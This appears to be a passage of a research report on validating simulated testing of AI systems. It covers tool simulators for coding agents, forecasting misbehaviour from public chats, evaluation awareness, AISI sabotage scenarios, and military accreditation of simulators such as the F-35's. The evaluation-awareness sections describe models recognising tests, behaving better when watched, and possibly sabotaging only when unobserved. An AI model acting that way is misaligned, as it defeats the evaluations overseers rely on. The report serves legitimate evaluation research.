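A programming agent's environment is harder to copy because the agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files. Williams and colleagues used a tool simulator, following ToolEmu, and tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent.

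They gave the tool simulator, a version of GPT-5.4, four aids:

- The record of the original session. If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary fault.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time. The simulator can run a command on the copy and report what happened, as long as the command doesn't need a network.
- A database of calls and replies from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
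- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would have returned.

Another version of GPT-5.4 acted as a *discriminator* to measure realism. It received the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases without the aids and in 49.5% with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

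The discriminator couldn't tell the endings apart, but a better one might. The simulator and the discriminator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may make the same mistakes about how a tool behaves. The researchers did improve the prompts of both in turn over eight rounds, which makes the test harder to pass.

A convincing reply can also be false. In *EnvSimBench*, described earlier, models often wrote exactly the right reply while getting the stored data wrong. A discriminator cannot detect that a simulated server lists four backups instead of three if both lists look normal. Running commands on a real copy of the code prevents some of these errors, but not those involving outside services that the agent tries to change.

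The average may also hide poor results in the sessions that matter most for safety. The original record is less helpful when the new model does something the old one didn't. For example, if the new model tries to delete a database that the old one left alone, the record contains no reply for the simulator to copy.

Comparing misbehaviour rates is a more direct check. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, the rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories, but the study doesn't compare those predictions with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

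### Public conversations for outside testers

Only the developer has the private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to have their conversations published. The researchers had each new model answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions based on WildChat about which of two models would show more of a given behaviour were right 63.9% of the time.

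The old conversations were much less useful for predicting behaviour in work with tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) identifies six behaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Forecasts for these six had errors about 37 times as large as those for the other behaviours. Calculator hacking was one of the six, but for GPT-5.1 it appeared in the WildChat test at about its real rate.

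Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on dishonest behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty grew more, about threefold, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic that, unlike WildChat, uses invented scenarios. In Petri, language models play the user and the tools in conversations designed to bring out serious misconduct, such as deception or resistance to oversight. Eleven models had results from both tests, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way.

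This agreement could mean that ordinary conversations provide some evidence of how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether that is right, because Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as giving in to users too easily. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious misconduct. The WildChat grader was an OpenAI model that may favour models from its own family, and the second grader they tried, which gave nearly the same ranking, was also from OpenAI. As with the robots described earlier, an accurate ranking would still leave the real failure rates unknown.

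### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and even then it would probably appear only once. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations, a form of importance sampling.

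Oversampling can't help with situations that no user has been in yet. If a new model is the first that can control a company's payments, old conversations won't show how it handles them. Testers have to invent scenarios for such cases, and the model may notice that a scenario is invented.

### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested, can change the model's behaviour even though nobody intended it to. A car's brakes, by contrast, work the same way on a test track as on a street unless an engineer has programmed the car to detect the track.

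*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model may be able to identify tests when asked, but never consider whether it is being tested while it works. It may also suspect a test without saying so, or say so and behave no differently. Recognising a test makes the result wrong only if it changes the model's behaviour.

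Models' ability to recognise tests is well established. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 37 open models, whose weights anyone can download. It measured the chance that a model gives a random test a higher "test" score than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best open model reached 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than guessing. People scored 0.819 in Needham and colleagues' study.

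Some of this skill is only sensitivity to format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that paired test-like wording with real purposes, or realistic wording with test purposes, the best score fell to 0.622. Several models that had done well before now scored near chance, because they had been reacting to whether a prompt looked like an exam question.

The deployment simulation study measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2:

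| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Its reasoning states that someone is testing its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Its reasoning considers how it is being graded or overseen | 0.12% | 0.84–76% |

In the first row, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read the finished record. It often relied on obvious clues, such as a request to create a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved homework or users trying out the model.

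Simulated deployment was close to real use. The model classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, and the other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. We would expect this, since everything except the last reply came from a real conversation. The test of the tool simulator is more demanding because the model receives invented replies while it works.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions doesn't measure how often it recognises one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six open models with a simple tool called a *probe*. They built it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a user or to an evaluator. The average difference in activity between the two versions gives a direction, and the probe measures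 how far the activity for a new prompt lies along it.

In every model, the probe separated tests from real conversations at some layer, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model recognised a test. The prompts that produced the most test-like activity were hardly more likely than others to make the model mention a test, and for most of the models a random direction predicted these mentions about as well as the probe did. A tester who reads only the reasoning could therefore miss most cases where a model recognises a test. However, the probe results don't show that the models used this information, and the test prompts also differed from the real conversations in topic and length.

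### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 disagree about how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, partly because they changed different things. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several of them. Schoen and colleagues edited a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested, which changed its rate of covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem changed the internal activity linked to test awareness, which made some models safer and others less safe. Knecht and colleagues added and removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most.

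Aranguri and Bloom found that models which mentioned a test often behaved more safely. This is a correlation, and the most alarming requests might make models both mention a test and act more cautiously.

When Anthropic suppressed internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. We would expect this if the model had been behaving better because it thought it was being tested. But suppressing a feature for suspicious content could also make a model less wary of suspicious requests, whether or not it thinks about tests.

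A model's behaviour may also depend on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing how well it follows instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits. If researchers group both kinds of reasoning together, the effects could partly cancel out and look small.

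Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, some with an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those stating that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% of those stating that the situation was real. Both added sentences may simply have made the models more careful, so this experiment doesn't show that they behave worse when nobody is testing them.

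Across models, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant, a strong link between how well a model spots tests and how much the framing of a request sways it. The other measures varied largely independently, so a developer can't use a single awareness score to judge how well a model's test results will hold in deployment.

The experiments show that awareness of being tested can change the verdict in some models and tests, but they don't give testers a correction to apply to a new model. Heidari and colleagues report, citing an Anthropic system card, that an outside evaluator has already declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

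### Why dangerous scenarios are easy to recognise

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish signs of simulation in the environment, such as an implausible reply from a tool, from signs in the task itself. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt Claude Code's tools and instructions inside Petri, gave the simulated agent ordinary tasks taken from the institute's own use of Claude Code, and asked models to tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing.

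The models did much better with the same environment and a dangerous task. In these scenarios, the agent worked as a research assistant at an AI company and had a chance to sabotage safety research. The models often explained that the situation was more sensitive than the ordinary sessions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 said without being asked that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

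The institute found no confirmed sabotage. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and their test couldn't rule that out.

Making the tools more realistic can't remove this clue, because it comes from how rare the situation is. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is in a test are

(q / p) × (number of tests / number of real conversations),

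where q is how often the situation occurs in tests and p is how often it occurs in real use. Suppose that one conversation in 100 is a test, and that an order to delete the only backup appears in one test in 1,000 but in one real conversation in 10 million. Then q/p is 10,000, and the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of a test, even if every file and reply is perfect. The importance sampling weight from earlier in this report is p/q. A generator that produces dangerous situations far more often than they occur, which is what makes it efficient, also gives the model more reason to suspect a test.

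However, a model that reasons this way would reach the same conclusion in the rare real case, since it sees the same evidence. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that if the tasks are the same in tests and in use, suspicion that comes from the task should arise in both, so the test remains representative. The argument fails if the real case contains a sign of reality that the test lacks. Even if it holds, a model that mistakes a real emergency for an exercise may do things it would otherwise avoid.

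### What testers can do about it

The simplest remedy is to build tests from real conversations, but this works only for situations that occur in deployment. For others, testers can at least remove clues that the model is being tested from the environment, as the institute did with its copy of Claude Code and ANCHOR did with its invented workplace. Instructions can also contain clues. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that some models stopped showing awareness when researchers removed instructions to reflect on their own thinking. It also reports that awareness depended on whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was.

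When the model suspects it is being tested, Petri can go back to an earlier point in the session and try a different approach. This produces more sessions in which the model never mentions a test, but a tester who keeps only those may be selecting the ones in which the model hid its suspicion or thought less about its situation. Souly and colleagues therefore report results for the last attempt, for any attempt and averaged over all attempts.

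Another approach is to change the model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently in tests. The adjusted model behaved in a test as it did with users. Hua and colleagues knew what success would look like because they had trained in the difference themselves, but testers of an ordinary model don't know this. Strong adjustments can also damage the model, and in experiments by Heidari and colleagues one model sometimes returned nothing. The tester also needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack.

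The IAPS policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that governments secure access for independent evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable and strengthen safeguards after release. Readable reasoning reveals a model's suspicion that it is being tested only if the model writes that suspicion down. Safeguards after release don't depend on whether the model recognised the test, but users are already exposed to the failure by the time they take effect.

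## How militaries, regulators and engineers judge a simulator

Someone has to decide whether to rely on a simulator even when testers can't compare it with reality in the conditions that matter most. Military organisations divide this judgement into verification, validation and accreditation. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) defines all three for any simulation that supports the department's decisions.

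*Verification* checks that the simulator matches its design. *Validation* measures how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. *Accreditation* officially certifies it for a specific purpose.

Suppose the design of a driving simulator specifies that a car brakes at 9 m/s² on a wet road. The simulated car should then stop from 30 mph in about 10 metres, and if it does, this part of the simulator passes verification. But if the real car brakes at only 6 m/s², it needs 15 metres, and the simulator is not valid for testing whether the car stops in time. An official might still accredit it for testing whether the driving software slows down after passing a school sign, because an error of 5 metres wouldn't change that result.

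The department requires a detailed statement of the intended use, including the kind of decision, how testers will run the simulator (for instance with a person in the loop or as Monte Carlo runs) and the outputs they will rely on. Testers must also record the simulator's version, its data sources, its known limitations and who made the accreditation decision. The effort should match the risk of relying on the results.

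The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model of foreign forces or their weapons is valid, so the developers of a simulated enemy missile can't approve it themselves.

### The F-35 Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35 fighter aircraft shows how long this process can take. The Pentagon depended on a simulator for test conditions it couldn't stage, and its operational test office, DOT&E, reported on the progress in its annual reports. DOT&E also supported the paper by Freeman, Robert and Wojton. The F-35 carries a pilot, and people planned its test missions, so the case involves neither an autonomous system nor AI-generated scenarios.

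The F-35's initial operational test began in 2018, and the test team flew real missions with two, four or eight aircraft. Devices on the ranges imitated the radar signals of surface-to-air missile systems. According to DOT&E's report for 2023, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the remaining missions needed modern threat systems that weren't available on open-air ranges.

The Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, provided simulated versions of those threats. Its main component is "F-35 in a box", a model of the aircraft and its mission systems. Other models represent the battlefield, the threats and friendly forces. The test plan required 64 missions in the simulator:

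| Mission | Trials |
|---|---|
| Defence against enemy aircraft | 11 |
| Defence against cruise missiles | 22 |
| Combined attacks on enemy aircraft, ground targets and air defences | 31 |

The simulator was late for years. In its report for 2019, DOT&E wrote that the project had fallen significantly behind schedule but had made good progress in the second half of the year. Two years later, DOT&E reported that verification and validation were still delaying the trials and that nobody had set an official date. In its report for 2022, DOT&E estimated that completion would come at the end of August 2023 and considered even that date at risk.

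The test team finished its open-air trials in June 2021, then waited more than two years for the simulator it needed for the operational test. Breaking Defense (2023) attributes the delays to technical problems and the pandemic.

The F-35 programme's executive committee accredited the simulator "with limitations" on 1 September 2023. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies against its requirements, affecting its models of the aircraft, the battlefield, and some threats and friendly forces. DOT&E reviewed the measures meant to compensate for them, concluded that the test would be adequate and approved it. The team then completed all 64 trials, finishing on 21 September, according to AFOTEC, the US Air Force's operational test centre.

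Accreditation therefore meant that officials knew about the simulator's deficiencies and judged them acceptable for this test, not that the simulator met all its requirements.

The trials served as evidence for a decision on full-rate production. In February 2024, DOT&E completed a classified report on the aircraft's effectiveness, suitability and survivability, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March, as DOT&E records in its report for 2024. By the time of the simulated trials, the manufacturer had already built over 900 F-35s, so the results came too late to affect the decision to build those aircraft. Because the February report is classified, the public can't check how closely the simulated missions agreed with the flown ones.

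Sixty-four trials are also too few to reveal rare failures. Even if the F-35 had succeeded in every trial, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 5%, and only for that mix of missions. The simulator was valuable because it let testers include threats missing from the ranges, but Freeman and colleagues also want simulation to provide thousands of runs.

The accreditation delay affected later tests too. The F-35 was already moving to new software and hardware, and each version requires an updated "F-35 in a box". Licensing problems with that model slowed the work further, and engineers still had to fix the 65 deficiencies. If developers retrain an AI system every few weeks, they could outpace an accreditation process that takes years.

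### Requirements for using simulated results

In December 2024, DOT&E issued detailed rules for simulations that replace live data in operational tests. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows simulation when real threats are unavailable or when safety, scale or other constraints prevent a live test.

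The agency responsible for the operational test first sets the acceptance criteria by deciding how accurate the simulator has to be and how much uncertainty is acceptable. The simulator's managers then plan the validation. They choose which measurements to compare with live data and which conditions to vary, and they must describe any important condition they leave out. They also calculate how many live tests and simulated runs they need.

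Testers use the simulator to predict a live result, run the live test and use the outcome to improve the simulator. They repeat this as the system matures, starting with individual components and working up to the complete system. The simulator must be accredited before the official simulated runs unless DOT&E grants a waiver. DOT&E also independently analyses the validation and the results for the programmes it oversees.

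The department forbids testers to validate a simulator with data they used to create, fit or train it. This could rule out comparisons like the one in *Sim2Val*, where the simulator had rebuilt each intersection from a recording of the real drive used in the comparison. Read strictly, the rule would require testers to rebuild an intersection from one drive and compare the simulation with another drive. For a world model, they would have to keep some recordings out of its training data for validation.

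The rules also separate statistical uncertainty, which testers can reduce by running more simulations, from systematic uncertainty, which more runs don't reduce. In the earlier cut-in example, a tester would have to report the narrow statistical margin and also estimate how far off the result could be if the cut-in frequency is wrong.

### Conditions without live data

The Department of Defense wants testers to collect live data in a way that keeps extrapolation to a minimum. Where there are no live data, the Department of Defense manual suggests several other sources of evidence:

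- Testers can vary the simulator's inputs to see which ones have a large effect on the result.
- They can compare the simulator with a more detailed one, or ask experts to review it.
- They can break the simulator into parts, validate each part and its connections to the others, and use laboratory tests where a test of the whole is impossible.
- They can use physical laws or other well-established knowledge to extend live results to new conditions, provided that they understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

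A lack of live data may prevent accreditation in some cases. The manual also requires numerical estimates of uncertainty when no live comparison is possible, though these can be rough. Testers must then at least state how large they think the error is, but a rough estimate is much weaker evidence than a measurement.

Physical laws can help us predict how a car's brakes will behave in untested conditions, but we have no similar law for how a neural network will respond to an unfamiliar picture. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that the department's methods for validating a simulator with few live tests don't work for conditions where there are no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear (a small change in conditions can cause a large change in behaviour).

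The small-car experiment gives a mild example, since moving the obstacles was enough to end the agreement between simulation and reality.

A simulator is also harder to check part by part when AI generates the surroundings. A conventional driving simulator has separate models of the tyres and the camera, which engineers can compare with laboratory measurements. A world model may produce the whole scene with a single network, so there is no separate tyre model to test.

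### Guidance on testing AI-enabled systems

The February 2025 guidebook is for government teams that test AI-enabled systems during development. It cites a Defense Science Board study that recommended exploring thousands of cases in simulation, then running real tests to confirm that simulated and real behaviour match in *corner cases*. These are unusual combinations of conditions at the edge of what the system can handle. Freeman and colleagues propose a similar approach. Under this approach, some of the hardest cases need live tests, although the guidebook recommends simulation partly because some conditions are too hazardous to stage.

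The Department of Defense wants the most detailed simulations to run the system's actual software in real time, with realistic inputs from simulated sensors or physical hardware. Any substitute for that software, or for the operating system and processors it will run on, may hide important failures. The government therefore has to buy the rights to use the software and have people who can keep the simulation up to date. This would address one problem Seif and colleagues describe, which is that government testers often can't get the contractor's data.

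The guidebook gives several reasons why such a simulation is hard to validate:

- A learned model can depend on details that people consider irrelevant. If the real camera adds a faint pattern to every picture and the simulator leaves it out, the system may behave differently in simulation.
- Small errors in the timing of sensor data or of the model's outputs can change the system's behaviour.
- Live tests usually cover only a small part of the conditions that testers want to simulate.
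- The real system, its sensors and its surroundings all involve randomness that is hard to reproduce.

Building and validating the simulation could therefore be a long and expensive project. One possible solution is to use a series of simulators with increasing fidelity, together with live tests. The more detailed simulators would check the simpler ones, particularly their simplifying assumptions. If a system has a separate monitor that can override the AI, testers might simulate the monitor in detail and the AI more roughly, presumably because safety depends mainly on the monitor.

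General military policy requires verification, validation and accreditation for machine-learning models used in defence processes. But when the guidebook appeared, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for doing this. A world model or language model that generates part of a test is also a machine-learning model, so an official asked to accredit one at that time would have had only the general policy to follow.

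A separate Department of Defense manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "truck". It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature, so it gives no procedures for testing software agents built on language models.

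For the systems it does cover, the manual requires a test set that the developers never see and that shares no items with the training data. The set can include synthetic data, but it must represent real operations and include some unfamiliar or erroneous inputs. Testers are supposed to keep expanding it. They also have to check the AI after engineers install it on its final hardware, because compressing or converting a model can change how it behaves.

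### AI-generated scenarios under the military rules

The department's general instruction and its simulation manual have no separate requirements for scenarios written by a generative model. However, the instruction also covers a simulation's associated data, which probably includes scenario files. If so, testers would have to document where the scenarios came from, and it would make sense to record the generator's version and the prompts.

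The manual's planning rules would be harder to satisfy. The validation plan has to list the test points for the simulator and justify them with mathematical methods of test design. A search algorithm can't provide this list in advance because it uses each result to choose the next scenario. Testers could run the search first, select scenarios from its results and finalize the list before the official runs. But those runs would then measure performance on selected difficult cases, and testers would still need the weights described earlier to estimate a failure rate in ordinary use.

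A generator could also produce scenarios outside the conditions for which officials accredited the simulator. Suppose they accredited a driving simulator only for dry roads at up to 30 mph, and a language model then writes a scenario at 50 mph in the rain. The scenario may run without errors, but nobody has established that the result is valid. Software could check each scenario against the accredited limits before the run. This is easy for speed and rainfall, but harder for conditions nobody may have thought to define, such as an unusual reflection.

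Random physical checks, like those in Euro NCAP's 2025 procedure, offer some further protection because a manufacturer can't adjust the simulation to match only the cases that testers will check.

### Interviews with people who test driving systems

Official documents describe how people should judge simulators. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners, each from a different company working on automated driving, to learn what engineers actually do. The companies, five of them large vehicle manufacturers, were in China, Sweden, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. The interviewees had 2 to 12 years of experience with automated driving.

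The interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, without deciding on the categories beforehand. Seven of the nine participants were people the team already knew or had met through industry projects, and none worked in the United States. The team didn't observe any tests or inspect company records. The study is therefore useful for learning what kinds of problems engineers face, but not how common they are.

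Eight of the nine described a sequence of tests that starts with models and moves on to real software, hardware and vehicles. They use simulation to run large numbers of scenarios and dangerous ones, then use tracks and public roads to test for effects the simulator leaves out. They sometimes return to simulation when the software changes.

The interviewees judged fidelity by the purpose of the test, much as the military rules require. They considered some simulators good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its cameras. They found perception especially difficult to simulate, because lighting, shadows and reflections take a lot of resources to reproduce accurately. This agrees with the small-car experiment, where unrealistic sensor data caused most of the wrong verdicts.

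One engineer said that a driving model may behave differently after engineers convert it from the software they trained it in and shrink it to fit the car's computer. The interviewees reported that teams then repeat the simulated tests, which is similar to the military requirement to evaluate a model on its final hardware.

They were less confident about AI-generated scenarios. One warned that scenarios from AI or optimisation methods can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. Another found it hard to judge whether generated camera images and laser-scanner data were realistic. Others saw benefits in combining AI-generated scenarios with large amounts of road data to find unexpected situations. But none reported an established method for deciding when scenarios are realistic enough or cover enough of what can happen on the road.

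Deciding when to stop testing was also difficult. The interviewees used requirements, collision counts, scenario coverage and mileage targets, but two also relied on experience when these measures were inconclusive. Two said that limited time and equipment restricted how much they could test. One company structured its evidence as a formal safety argument, but its interviewee said it was still hard to determine what "safe enough" meant.

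### A workshop on generative AI in simulation testing

*Generative AI in Simulation-Based Test Environments for Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sadrnezhaad, Hernández López and colleagues, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop with 33 participants, including university researchers and staff from six companies headquartered in Sweden. Three of the companies were in the automotive sector, and the others worked in aerospace, communications and cybersecurity. The smallest had about 60 employees and the largest up to 95,000.

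The companies gave eight presentations on their experience, difficulties and hopes. Participants then discussed research priorities in five mixed groups. Two researchers analysed the notes and the groups' written summaries, and two others reviewed the analysis. Since the organisers asked about hopes for generative AI, the workshop is better evidence of what companies want than of what works.

Few of the companies had much experience to report. One automotive company had experimented with AI to create near-accident scenarios and build maps from recorded drives. The aerospace company used neural networks to model water and its radar reflections. The communications company had used generative AI to write test cases and documentation, but the team that attended had not used it in simulators itself. The cybersecurity company reported no experience with generative AI in testing.

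The participants wanted AI to produce rare scenarios and more realistic surroundings. They worried about invented details in generated tests, and one group asked how anyone could prove that AI-generated data and models were trustworthy. Another pointed out that companies can't run every scenario, so they need a way to pick the most valuable ones. Sadrnezhaad and colleagues found no well-defined metrics for judging generated scenarios automatically. Much of the research they reviewed relied on people checking scenarios by hand, which would take too long at industrial scale.

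The cybersecurity company had a problem with validation because its customers are security authorities that restrict access to their data and working systems. The company hoped an accurate simulation of a customer's network would persuade the customer to share real data. But engineers need real data to show the simulation is accurate, so they might have to start with the limited information the customer is willing to release.

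Overall, Sadrnezhaad and colleagues concluded that current generative AI was better suited to exploration and one-off tasks than to routine automated testing.

### Where practice meets the official requirements

The table compares some of the Pentagon's requirements with what engineers reported in the two studies. The engineers' companies were not necessarily subject to those requirements.

| Official requirement | What engineers reported |
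|---|---|
| Judge a simulator for a specific use | The driving engineers choose simulators according to what each test needs to show |
| Set acceptance criteria in advance | One engineer compares results with requirements set before the tests, while two rely partly on experience |
| Compare the simulator with live data | The aerospace company compares simulated results with data from real flights |
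| Estimate the simulator's error | The measures that the driving engineers named, such as collisions and comfort, mostly describe the car's performance |
| Check that synthetic data represent real conditions | Neither study found an established way to do this for generated scenarios |

Engineers come closest to the official requirements when they match a simulator to its purpose and follow simulated tests with physical ones. The aerospace company's comparison with flight data is also close to what the military calls validation, although the workshop paper doesn't report how large the differences were or how much error the company would accept.

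The larger shortfall is in measuring the simulator's own error. Song and colleagues propose that companies define their safety claims first, record the source and purpose of each scenario, and check whether the simulator is suitable before using its results. These steps would bring industrial practice closer to the military process, but nobody has yet evaluated the proposal in a complete industrial project.

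Even a company that followed every step would have to choose how much risk and uncertainty to accept. The Pentagon makes an accreditation authority responsible for setting those limits, but its simulation manual gives no general number for how accurate a simulator must be. For the F-35, officials accepted 65 known deficiencies because they judged the test adequate without fixing them first. Officials assessing a driverless car or a software agent would have to make a similar judgement while knowing less about which simulator errors could change the system's behaviour.
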